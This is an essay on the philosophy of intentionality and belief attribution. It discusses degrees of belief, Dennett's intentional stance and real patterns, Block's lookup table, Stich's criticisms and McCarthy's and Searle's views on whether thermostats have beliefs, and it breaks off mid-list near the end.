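# Degrees and thresholds of intentionality, and when belief attributions are literal

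## What intentionality, belief and degree mean here

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not themselves about anything (Dennett and Haugeland 1987). Philosophers disagree over which things have this property and whether there is a threshold for having it. Some put thermostats, clams, dogs and people on a single scale. Others hold that a thing must meet some definite condition, such as having a language, to represent the world, or to have beliefs about it. The disagreement affects how to interpret sentences of the form "X believes that p", which people apply freely to infants, pets, chess programs and, lately, language models. Much of the argument uses words with several meanings, and "degree" causes the most confusion.

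### Aboutness

The word "intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for aiming or stretching toward something. Medieval logicians had the idea, and Franz Brentano brought it into modern philosophy in 1874, claiming that all mental phenomena have it and nothing physical does. Intentionality has little to do with intending. An intention to go shopping is one of many states that have intentionality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* also lists beliefs, hopes, love and hatred.

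Suppose Ana believes that there is milk in the fridge. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, uses milk in the fridge as an example of the kind of case where belief looks like a plain matter of fact. Ana's belief is about the fridge in her kitchen, not her idea of it.

Now suppose that her flatmate finished the milk during the night. Ana's belief is the same as it was yesterday, but there is no longer any milk for it to be about. Ordinary relations hold only between things that exist, so Ana cannot sit on a chair that does not exist. Yet people have believed in Poseidon, and chemists once had detailed beliefs about phlogiston, a substance that never existed. Dennett and Haugeland show that such beliefs are not about ideas. An atheist can agree that the idea of Poseidon exists without believing in Poseidon, and someone who wants a two-ton diamond does not want the idea of one, because they already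 have that. Brentano came to doubt that aboutness was a true relation. In 1911 he suggested calling it "quasi-relational", because the person thinking has to exist and the thing thought of does not.

Replacing words in a belief report with others that pick out the same thing can also turn a true report into a false one. If Ana is standing next to the fridge, and the fridge is the most expensive object in the flat, then she is standing next to the most expensive object in the flat, whatever she thinks of it. But she can believe that there is milk in the fridge without believing that there is milk in the most expensive object in the flat. This sensitivity to wording causes trouble with creatures that have no words of their own, since any report of their beliefs has to use our words.

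### Correctness conditions

Ana's belief is true if there is milk in the fridge and false if there is none. This is its correctness condition, which is how the world has to be for the state to be true or accurate. Other states have correctness conditions too. One example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* is an accurate visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red. Below, a representation is an internal state with a correctness condition, and its content is what it represents.

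Aboutness is slightly wider than this, because desires have it too. Ana's desire for milk is about milk, but if there is none, she is disappointed, not mistaken. Philosophers say that beliefs ought to fit the world, whereas desires are not wrong just because they fail to match it.

Many things vary reliably with something else but have no correctness condition. Frost in a freezer may build up faster in a humid kitchen, but frost can't be mistaken about humidity. Dennett and Haugeland use a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters to examine what else is needed for a mistake to be possible. A quarter puts the machine into a state that releases a drink, and some metal slugs put it into the same state by the same physical laws. Accepting a slug counts as an error because the machine's designers and owners want it to detect quarters, not because of anything inside the machine.

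Then somebody ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal as the American quarter. If the local drinks franchise chooses the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though the mechanism has not changed. Many philosophers conclude that the machine has only derived intentionality, borrowed from the people who use it, while human minds have the original kind. Dennett rejects the contrast and thinks our own states get their content in the same way.

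### Representing and believing

To believe something is to take it to be true and to let it guide inference and action. If Ana believes there is milk in the fridge, she will go to the kitchen when she wants white coffee, say "yes" if someone asks whether there is milk, and be surprised to find none. If she learns that her flatmate will shop only if the milk has run out, she will conclude that her flatmate won't shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) reports that many philosophers have roughly this cluster of causes and effects in mind when they speak of belief, though they disagree about which of them are essential and whether they must involve an underlying inner representation.

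A state could have a correctness condition and do almost none of this. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points down as well as north, so bacteria that follow it swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a subsystem represents a condition when its function is to enter a certain state only if that condition holds. On that account, the magnets represent the direction of safe water, and they can misrepresent it. Dretske still denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such systems, built up partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour.

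We therefore need to specify what a minimum condition is a minimum for. Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) concerns the lower of the two borders, between the mere registration of information by the senses and perception. Donald Davidson was concerned with the upper one. He argued that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, which includes understanding that beliefs can be false. A cat might meet Burge's condition and fail Davidson's without the two philosophers contradicting each other, so good evidence that cats perceive would not refute Davidson's argument.

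### Four things that come in degrees

Credence is the most familiar of them. It is a person's confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Ana thinks it three times as likely that there is milk as that there is none, her credence that there is milk is 0.75, and on the standard account she should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if there is. Even a very high credence can fall short of belief. A lottery ticket holder may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still, many people feel, regard the matter as open and not *believe* that it will lose. *Beliefs Do Not Come in Degrees* (Moon 2017) argues that a belief can be more or less confident, or harder or easier to give up, without being more or less of a belief, just as a tree's height comes in degrees but the tree does not. If so, the fact that confidence is graded does not show that belief is.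 This point does not by itself settle whether a creature could be partway to having beliefs.

Beliefs can also differ in how rich their content is. A dairy chemist and a toddler may both think that there is milk in the fridge, but the chemist's thought connects with fat, proteins and spoilage, and rules out many more things that resemble milk. Dennett argues in *True Believers* that content grows richer as a system gains more ways of finding out about a thing and acting on what it finds, until hardly anything else could stand in for that thing.

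Degree can also mean the extent to which someone meets the conditions for believing. The cluster described above has many members, and a person can have some without the rest. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if they were not. He holds that it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it.

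The degree to which an attribution is true is a property of the sentence, not of the person it describes. Smith, in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), defends truth values between truth and falsehood, and "he is tall", said of a man of medium height, could have one of these values. This theory of how vague words work is contested, and one can reject it while accepting everything in the previous paragraph.

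An example shows how these differ. A five-year-old girl says "Daddy is a doctor," a case Dennett has used since 1969 and returns to in Big Think's *Who's Your Daddy?*. She is quite sure, so her credence is close to 1, but she could not tell a doctor from a quack, has never heard of a medical licence, and may be hazy about what a daddy is. Dennett says that she only "sort of" believes it, and that belief comes in degrees because comprehension does. Robert Stalnaker made the idea more precise by treating belief as ruling out the possibilities in which the belief is false. The child rules out only some of them. She can exclude the possibility that her father drives a bus, for example, but not that he treats patients with a forged diploma.

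In slightly different cases, the four quantities change separately. If her brother tells her that Daddy is secretly a spy, her credence that he is a doctor may drop to a half while her understanding of what a doctor is stays the same. A hospital administrator who doubts the father's paperwork might also have a credence of a half, but understand very fully what a doctor is.

Richness and the extent of believing are harder to separate, and Dennett does not distinguish them. Perhaps the girl half-believes that her father is a doctor. Or perhaps she wholly believes something thinner, for instance that he is one of the people who make sick people better. She acts on that, draws what conclusions she can from it, and would be astonished to find it false. On this second description, she fully meets the conditions for belief, though the content of her belief is thin. Inferring partial belief from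 partial understanding requires a further premise, that what she believes, if she believes anything here, is what an adult means by saying that her father is a doctor. Conversely, Schwitzgebel's subjects may understand perfectly what they are asserting and still fall short of believing it.

Finally, two people could agree on every fact about the girl and still differ over the sentence "She believes that Daddy is a doctor." One might call it simply true, arguing that we ordinarily attribute beliefs to people who know very little about the subject. For example, most people who believe that boron is an element know almost nothing else about boron. The other might call the sentence 0.6 true, or neither true nor false.

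Of the four, the extent of believing matters most for deciding where belief begins, followed closely by richness. Credence is mostly irrelevant, because someone with a credence of 0.5 about the milk is undecided about it but just as capable of belief as anyone else.

### Graded, threshold and mixed views

On a graded view, systems meet the conditions for intentionality, or for belief, to different degrees, and no particular point marks where real intentionality or belief starts. Dennett, the standard example, sees "no magic moment" between the simplest control device, such as a thermostat, and a system that really represents its surroundings. On a threshold view, a system doesn't represent or believe anything unless it meets a stated minimum condition. A mixed view sets a minimum condition and allows differences of degree among the systems that meet it. Dretske's position is mixed. His minimum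 condition for representing is having the function of indicating something, and he thought the question of how much more structure a *believer* needs was merely one of terminology.

These views are less opposed than they look, for two reasons.

A threshold can be vague. Suppose that an animal must be able to keep track of an object's size as its distance changes in order to represent. This leaves open how many distances the animal must handle, and how accurately. A defender of the condition can admit that some animals are borderline and still insist that a bacterium clearly fails it. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline Consciousness*, sets out the parallel options for consciousness: nothing has it, everything has it, there is a sharp line, or the property is vague and some cases are indeterminate. A threshold theorist about belief can take the last option.

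The other reason is that a graded view can still exclude some things altogether. Dennett's, the best-known graded view, excludes the lectern in his lecture room. One could attribute to the lectern a belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes it because the attribution yields no prediction that we did not already have.

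The two sides still disagree about things that are above the bottom of the scale but well short of the proposed condition. For Dennett, the lectern has no intentionality and the thermostat has a very small amount. For a threshold theorist, the thermostat may have plenty of whatever the scale measures, such as reliable responses to its surroundings, and still not represent or believe anything. Similarly, a person can have quite a lot of money and still fall short of the minimum deposit for a mortgage, which is different from having no money.

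Dennett calls attributions of belief and other mental states a "motley assortment", ranging from serious claims to mere manners of speaking, and he doubts that anyone could sort them except by decree. His opponents think the extreme cases are easy to sort. They count talk of what the drinks machine "perceives" as metaphor and talk of what Ana believes as literal. When someone says that a clam, a five-year-old or a language model believes that p, is the sentence true in the ordinary sense of its words? If not, is it a borderline case, an approximation, a truth in some new sense of "believes", or a figure of speech?

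## Dennett's intentional stance and belief without a sharp beginning

Dennett approaches the question of what has beliefs by asking how people predict what things will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three predictive strategies, or "stances".

From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from what we know about its material state and the laws of nature. A cook does this when working out what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that each part will work as designed. Anyone who glances at an alarm clock can tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is full of liquid helium, the assumption fails and we have to return to the physical stance.

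When we take the intentional stance toward a system, we treat it as a rational agent and expect it to do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's example was a chess computer. Even in 1971, the best ones were too complicated for their own designers to predict from the program, let alone from the circuits. An opponent did better by working out the computer's best move and expecting it to play that.

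### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

Suppose a mouse can see a cat at a hole on its left and some cheese at a hole on its right. We treat the mouse as rational and work out that, given what it can see, it ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right. We also work out that it ought to want to eat and to avoid being eaten. An agent with those beliefs and desires would go right, so we predict that the mouse will go right. We can make this prediction without knowing anything about its brain or its previous experience of mazes.

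In *True Believers*, Dennett says that the beliefs a system ought to have are all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. This is why nobody believes a man who watched someone load a gun and then says he didn't know it was loaded. False beliefs need a special explanation, which mostly consists of true beliefs. For example, someone might believe a false rumour because she correctly believes that Jones told her and that Jones is no fool. We start by attributing desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We also start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our estimate when the system's behaviour falls short.

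Predictions from the intentional stance are often coarse. We can't foresee the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be confident that she will side with the unions against her party. In a typical chess position, the stance narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

In 1971, Dennett thought it did not matter whether the chess computer *really* had beliefs, because we could call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. But ten years later, in *True Believers*, he claimed that any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Such a system believes that p if the most predictive interpretation of it includes the belief that p. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs that the best rationalising interpretation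 of its behaviour assigns to it.

### The lectern and the Martians

The lectern seems to meet this definition, since the prediction that it will stay put never fails. Dennett excluded it because we already knew it would stay put. When the philosopher Mark Richard pressed him on the case, Dennett (1994) added in *Get Real* that one successful prediction counts for very little. We can keep making new predictions about a person, many of them about situations nobody has considered before, and most will come true, whereas we can only repeat the same prediction about the lectern.

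However, an engineer who understands a thermostat's wiring also gains nothing by attributing beliefs to it, and perhaps a sufficiently clever observer would gain nothing by attributing beliefs to us. Robert Nozick made this objection with a story about Martians who can follow every particle on Wall Street and calculate the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without needing the intentional stance. If the lectern isn't a believer because we can predict it without mentioning beliefs, then it seems that we aren't believers from the Martians' point of view.

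Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. He could have moved his fingers differently and used different words, and the market would have responded in the same way. Each of these alternatives is a way of ordering 500 shares. Martians who cannot see this miss a regularity, even though they predicted every movement correctly.

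Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. The Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, repeating her husband's news that he will be home within the hour with his boss, and asking him to buy wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating the whole journey, including when the car slows at a junction and avoids a collision, so the Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian.

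In *Get Real*, Dennett grants that some unimaginably long list of physical conditions would match every prediction we make from the intentional stance. The same is true of "is a herbivore", yet no one concludes that being a herbivore is subjective. This seems a good answer to the charge that belief is subjective, but it does not show that the pattern the Martians miss is what we *mean* by belief. Dennett also still needs a better account of why the lectern has no beliefs. His reason is that treating it as a believer predicts nothing we didn't already know, and the Martians could say the same about us.

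### Patterns as shorter descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offered a test that does not depend on what an observer knows. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, so the rows together form five black squares with gaps between them. His program added a different amount of random noise to each picture, from 1% in frame D to 50% in frame F. The squares are obvious in D but invisible in F.

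One way to send someone a frame is to state the colour of every dot. This listing, or "bit map", takes 900 bits. If the frame is regular, a shorter message will do, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…". Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

To check how much noise this allows, suppose the noise percentage is the chance that a dot has the wrong colour. Picking out one dot from 900 takes ten bits, so a list of exceptions quickly becomes long. A more efficient code can use the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones, and information theory sets a limit on how short its messages can be on average.

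| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots expected | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Dennett's own method of listing the exceptions therefore works well for D, saves no space for B, and takes more space than the bit map for the rest. But his conclusion still holds, because a better code is shorter than the bit map for every frame except F. Ordinary image compression gives similar results. Geometry Matters reproduces a test in which the philosopher Tyler Millhouse compressed six increasingly noisy checkerboards, each originally 65 KB. The compressed files ranged from 1 KB for the cleanest to the full 65 KB for the noisiest.

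A description can also be useful without correcting its errors. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using the simple rule of black and white squares, and accepts that he will lose a third of his bets. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and loses only 5% of the time, but works much harder on each bet. Both can get rich, and Dennett thinks both of their patterns are real. By contrast, nobody has got rich by betting on astrology.

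Dennett uses the Game of Life to get from dots to beliefs. The game is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a working computer out of around ten trillion of these cells and program it to play chess. An observer could predict its next move by updating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by looking for a good chess move. The second method will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine, but it takes vastly less work.

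This gives a better reason for excluding the lectern. "It stays where it is" is about as short as a description can be, and adding a belief and a desire only makes it longer. Attributing beliefs and desires to people makes the description of their behavior shorter, even if no Martian needs the shorter description.

The same test can leave questions about belief without an answer. Suppose that Brown and Jones now have rival interpretations of a woman, Ella. Both interpretations predict her well over the years, but they fail on different occasions, and only Brown's predicts that she will decide to kill herself. Dennett argues that even if she does, this needn't show that Brown was right about her beliefs all along, since his interpretation has also failed at times. There may be two real patterns and no deeper fact about which contains her real beliefs. Millhouse (2021) observes that it is unclear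 how much realism is left in this position, and proposes a stricter test. On this test, a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program could faithfully interpret the system as having it.

### The "sorta" operator

Dennett later used the word "sorta" for the cases in between. His 2012 essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* describes a computer as a stack of levels. The central processor doesn't know what arithmetic is, but it reliably adds numbers when instructed to, so it "sorta" understands addition. Several levels up, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger.

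To say that a part "sorta understands addition" is to say that it does addition well enough to build on. An engineer working on one level of the stack has to assume that the parts below can do their jobs. Dennett thinks that minds must have come about in this way, from parts with no understanding at all. He says there is "no principled line" above which true comprehension begins, and he includes himself, saying that he only sorta understands E=mc².

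This view does not require crediting machines and animals with much comprehension, since comprehension can lack a sharp beginning and still be very slight in most things. In the same essay, Dennett says that robots have not reached "real" understanding, though they are getting closer. Replying to a critic, Dennett (2018) recommends treating the lack of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence overturns it.

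But "sorta" believing is hard to reconcile with *True Believers*, which counted a predictable system as a believer "in the fullest sense". If the chess program only sorta believes that its queen is in danger, then either predictive success is not enough for full belief or the program is not yet predictable enough.

### What comes in degrees

Predictive success comes in degrees, and systems also differ in how many beliefs they have. Dennett allows the simple thermostat about half a dozen, before imagining how to enrich it. But a system can have few beliefs without only partly believing them, just as someone who owns six books can fully own each one.

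Dennett holds that believing just is being predictable in the right way, but his dot pictures suggest that more predictable systems don't therefore believe more. Any saving over the bit map is enough to make a pattern real, so the squares in the noisy frame E are as real as those in D, even though the frames differ in noise and in how much a description saves. The phrase "reliably and voluminously" requires more than a tiny saving, and since neither adverb has an exact cut-off, it leaves borderline cases. That looks like a threshold with a vague edge, a position many of Dennett's opponents could accept.

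Predictability can also vary for reasons unrelated to belief. A poker player who bluffs at random is harder to predict at the table than a mouse is near a cat, but that doesn't make the player any less of a believer. Dennett could answer that the player is predictable in thousands of other ways. We would then need to know how to weigh the number of successful predictions against their reliability, and *True Believers* gives no rule for this.

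*Get Real* gives a better argument that believing itself is graded. Dennett calls talk of beliefs a "hugely idealized oversimplification" of psychology. An ideal believer could use any of its beliefs in any inference where they were relevant. No actual person can do this, so if it were a strict requirement, there would be no believers. Dennett treats it as an ideal that systems approximate to different degrees, and he draws a comparison with an FM tuner. If someone alters a good tuner until it picks up only one station, or two at once, engineers don't worry about whether it is a very bad FM tuner or has stopped being one. The computer scientist John McCarthy had made a related point in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), arguing that concepts like belief are meaningful only within approximate theories. On this version of the view, a thermostat and a person differ in how closely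 they fit the ideal, and neither fits it perfectly.

### Block's lookup table

If belief depends on patterns in behaviour, a system's internal processes should matter only through their effects on behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued against this kind of view, holding that two systems could behave alike, and be disposed to do so in every possible situation, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

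Block's example is a machine for holding conversations. Its programmers list every possible conversation of, say, an hour, and keep the ones in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block thinks the machine plainly has no intelligence, even though we could predict its replies from the intentional stance as well as we predict a person's.

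Nobody could build the table, because if the judge could choose among a thousand remarks at each of thirty turns, it would have to cover 10⁹⁰ possible sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett had similarly argued in *True Believers* that making a system's inputs or vocabulary even ten percent larger tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. A brain is finite, compact and fast, so it must have some efficient way of organising what it represents. Dennett concludes that his test, which seems to be only about behaviour, severely restricts what a genuine believer can be like inside.

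In *Get Real*, Dennett adds that a brain full of sawdust or jelly could not sustain beliefs, because a believer needs parts that can change state as its beliefs change. When critics ask whether this is a conceptual truth or a law of nature, he declines to answer. He compares the question to asking physicists whether something that attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment of a magnet would be a magnet. If physicists found such a thing, he thinks, they would have more important problems than what to call it.

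Dennett also denies that looking up an answer is a sign of stupidity. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake at night composing witty replies to every remark he might hear, and had memorised them with an index, they would still be his jokes. Any table of clever answers must come from intelligent work, even if someone did that work long before the conversation.

This is true of any table we are likely to meet, but it gives Block part of what he wants. Unlike Wilde, the machine did not write its own replies. Dennett admits that inspecting such a machine might leave us unsure *who* the intelligent agent was. If the answer is the programmers, then the machine's behaviour was excellent evidence that a mind existed but poor evidence of where it was. Hanoch Ben-Yami offers a different defence in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its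 internal processes.

### Stich on mistakes and puppets

People often make arithmetic mistakes, which an ideally rational agent would never do. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprinted essay from the early 1980s, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. The obvious explanation is that the boy isn't very good at arithmetic yet, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Similarly, an astronaut may put a spacecraft into a spin by forgetting to allow for an asteroid visible through the window. These are ordinary explanations in terms of belief, and Stich argues that they make no sense if believers are by definition ideally rational.

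Stich finds two responses in Dennett's work. Sometimes Dennett suggests that we cannot coherently describe what a seriously irrational person believes, which is implausible for the boy with the lemonade. At other times, he allows us to correct the ideal of rationality for known human weaknesses, but insists that it remains the foundation. Stich prefers the second response but sees no need for the ideal as a foundation. On his own account, to say that someone believes that p is to say that they are in a state *similar* to the one that would lead us to assert p sincerely. We can easily describe people who make our own kinds of mistake, but not people whose reasoning is very unlike ours.

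Stich's account also makes belief attribution a matter of degree, because it depends on how similar a system is to us. Dennett's depends instead on how closely the system approximates perfect rationality. A flawless logician whose inferences are quite unlike ours might therefore do well on Dennett's scale and badly on Stich's.

Stich's other objection concerns the internal causes of behaviour. Dennett once remarked that we can imagine discovering that some "people" are organic puppets under remote control from Mars, and that this would upset our view of them as believers. Stich asks why it should, since the puppets are as predictable as anyone else and so have beliefs by Dennett's definition. If we would stop attributing beliefs to them on finding the receivers in their heads, then having beliefs, in the ordinary sense, depends partly on how behaviour is produced.

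Dennett's argument about internal complexity only partly helps him here. Behaviour as varied and sensible as ours requires elaborate organisation, but that organisation need not be inside the body we are watching. The organisation behind the puppets' behaviour is largely on Mars, and much of the organisation behind the lookup table's answers was in its programmers' heads. To say that a particular system believes something, we need to know how much of the processing behind its behaviour it does itself.

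## The thermostat as the smallest candidate for a believer

A thermostat does all of its own processing, but it does very little, so if it has beliefs, having beliefs requires almost nothing. McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that thermostats do have beliefs, "partly as a provocation" to people who thought that attributing beliefs to machines was sloppy.

For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to thermostats was legitimate but not very useful.

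### McCarthy's belief predicate

Someone who knows how a machine works can write a rule that matches its internal states with sentences. McCarthy writes this rule as B(s, p), meaning that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. The machine doesn't have to contain the sentences, so they can be in any language that suits us. We can write a B in English for a dog or a corporation.

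Anyone can make up a B, including one on which a thermostat always believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. McCarthy thought it impossible to write a single formula that would read off the beliefs of any machine in any surroundings. He proposed criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs instead. A "good" B assigns the beliefs that we would expect the machine to have, whether or not they are true. His main criteria are these:

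- The beliefs should include some of their own obvious consequences.
- They should change in reasonable ways and not too quickly. New beliefs should follow from old ones, or come from observation or communication.
- They should be as consistent as possible, although McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and to people.
- Some of them should state goals, in the form "It would be good if…", and the machine should do what it believes will achieve those goals.
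- If two assignments account equally well for what the machine does and for how its states change, the one with fewer beliefs is better.

The last criterion rules out a stone as a believer because it just sits there, and it would rule out Dennett's lectern for the same reason. Complexity alone doesn't qualify a machine. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but McCarthy found it hard to ascribe any beliefs or goals to one.

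If more than one B satisfies the criteria, McCarthy counts the machine as believing p only if all the reasonably good assignments agree that it does.

### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting and off when it is a degree warmer. Within the two-degree band between those points, it leaves the heat as it is. If someone sets it to 20 degrees, the simplest B looks like this:

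| Temperature reading | Sentence assigned by B | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19° | "The room is too cold" | Signals the furnace to start |
| 19° to 21° | "The room is OK" | Nothing, so the heat stays on or off |
| Above 21° | "The room is too hot" | Signals the furnace to stop |

McCarthy adds only one goal, "The room should be OK". He does not ascribe to the thermostat any opinion about the weather or even about whether the heat is on, or any beliefs about its own beliefs.

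This assignment does well on most of the criteria. The beliefs come from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal. They are also consistent, because B never assigns "the room is too hot" and "the room is too cold" at the same time. McCarthy says they are consistent because they are independent of one another, which isn't quite right, since a room can't be both too hot and too cold.

The assignment is weakest at including the obvious consequences of the beliefs it lists. "The room is too cold" implies "The room is not too hot", which is missing from the table. Adding it would not change what the thermostat does, so the economy criterion counts against adding it. McCarthy grants that the thermostat does no reasoning, so its states guide only action, whereas a belief normally guides inference too.

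McCarthy also mentions a second assignment, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. It is handier if the thermometer might be faulty, but he isn't sure which assignment is better. If both are good, his rule about agreement implies that the thermostat can believe nothing even when the room is too cold. In a room at 17 degrees, the first assigns "The room is too cold", and the second assigns "It is 17 degrees" and "It should be 20 degrees", so they have no sentence in common. We can fix this by adding "The room is too cold" to the second list as an obvious consequence, but then the thermostat has a belief only because we have credited it with a conclusion it never drew.

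McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to understand them, and that doing so brings only a "modest" intellectual benefit. He also concedes that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold only in a sense that doesn't require understanding the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the device. Anyone who thinks believers must have concepts will take this as a reason to deny that the thermostat believes anything.

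Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has a modest benefit, mostly in repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The fault was a stuck valve, but thinking about false beliefs had given him two sensible places to look. For the same reason, he would say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace.

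### Dennett's enriched thermostat

McCarthy doubted that radically different assignments of beliefs would be equally good for any system of practical interest. He compared assigning beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. But a thermostat is like a very short message, and in *True Believers* Dennett shows how easy it is to find another assignment for it.

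He starts by allowing the thermostat a few beliefs, such as that the boiler is on and that turning on the boiler is the way to make the room warmer. Then he removes most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of a boiler or of heat, so it would be more accurate to say it believes that some thing A is too F, and that doing K will change this. The same control unit would regulate the water in a tank if we connected it to a float and a valve, and with other connections it could regulate the speed of a train. Its beliefs are about this boiler only because someone connected it to this boiler.

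Dennett then makes additions to the device:

1. He gives it more senses. A simple eye can pick out people who are huddled and shivering, and an ear lets them tell it how cold they are.
2. He gives it some facts about geography. If it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold.
3. He gives it more to do. It chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

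Each addition leaves fewer environments in which the device would work. The original control unit could regulate almost any quantity that needs to stay within limits, but a device that looks for shivering people and orders heating oil would be useless in a water tank. Eventually, we can't think of anywhere else to put it, and Dennett says it now has beliefs about heat and about this very room. The additions also give each internal state a larger role. The device now has several ways to conclude that the room is cold, and it can use that conclusion as a premise in deciding what to do about the fuel.

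By this stage, the device and its surroundings constrain each other. Each state of the device suits only very specific surroundings, and if those surroundings change, the device detects the change and moves into a state that suits the new ones. Dennett thinks this tight fit is what we mean when we say that something represents its environment. Because the fit improves gradually, he finds no single point at which the device begins to represent its surroundings.

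The fit is never perfect, even for us. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that what people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. If someone swapped you with your replica on Twin Earth during the night, you wouldn't notice, just as the control unit can't tell a room from a tank. Dennett concludes that we differ from the thermostat only in degree, but by so much that we can learn very little about how a person works from how a thermostat works.

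This argument makes a good case that content becomes more specific by degrees, but it is less clear that the device becomes more of a believer. A lock that opens for only one key requires something very specific of its surroundings, yet it has no beliefs. Dennett could answer that the lock doesn't adjust when someone tries a different key, so the constraint runs in only one direction. But then, besides counting the environments in which a device would work, we need to ask how well it detects changes and what it infers from them. The plain thermostat detects one kind of change and infers nothing. Someone who holds a threshold view could accept every step of Dennett's story and still think that one kind of addition, perhaps the first that allows the device to infer something, matters more than the others.

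### Searle and as-if intentionality

The philosopher John Searle thought the thermostat showed what was wrong with the whole approach. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) attacks "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. Searle quoted McCarthy's claim about thermostats and took it to mean that the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the same sense that our spouses and children do.

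Searle openly declined to argue against the claim that thermostats have beliefs. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. Real beliefs, he said, would have content and could be right or wrong about the world, and they could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He also argued that if thermostats, telephones and light switches all have beliefs, then "the mind is everywhere", and a theory of mind can no longer explain how minds differ from livers.

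In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, a draft reply, McCarthy (1980) denied that his view committed him to saying that telephones and light switches have beliefs. He held that ascribing beliefs is useful only for systems that someone can best describe that way, and that thermostats are sometimes among them. We might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot, which is a good explanation because the child already knows about being fooled. McCarthy also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which we include in the number system even though nobody needs a number system to count one thing. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) refined the comparison, with the thermostat as one and a stone as zero.

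This answers the charge that the mind is everywhere. But attributing beliefs to a thermostat helps to explain it to a child and doesn't help a heating engineer, which raises the same problem as Nozick's Martians. The comparison with numbers is also imperfect, because the laws of addition apply to 1 exactly as they do to 1,000, while McCarthy's criterion about obvious consequences fits people fairly well but doesn't fit thermostats.

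Searle's objection is compatible with mental states coming in degrees. He says that he understands stories in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese, and that his car and adding machine understand nothing. He insists that a programmed computer has zero understanding, rather than a partial understanding like his of German.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle explained what he thinks we are doing when we talk about thermostats in this way. He compared three statements:

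- "I am thirsty", from someone who has drunk nothing all day, is literally true. It reports *intrinsic* intentionality, a real mental state of the speaker.
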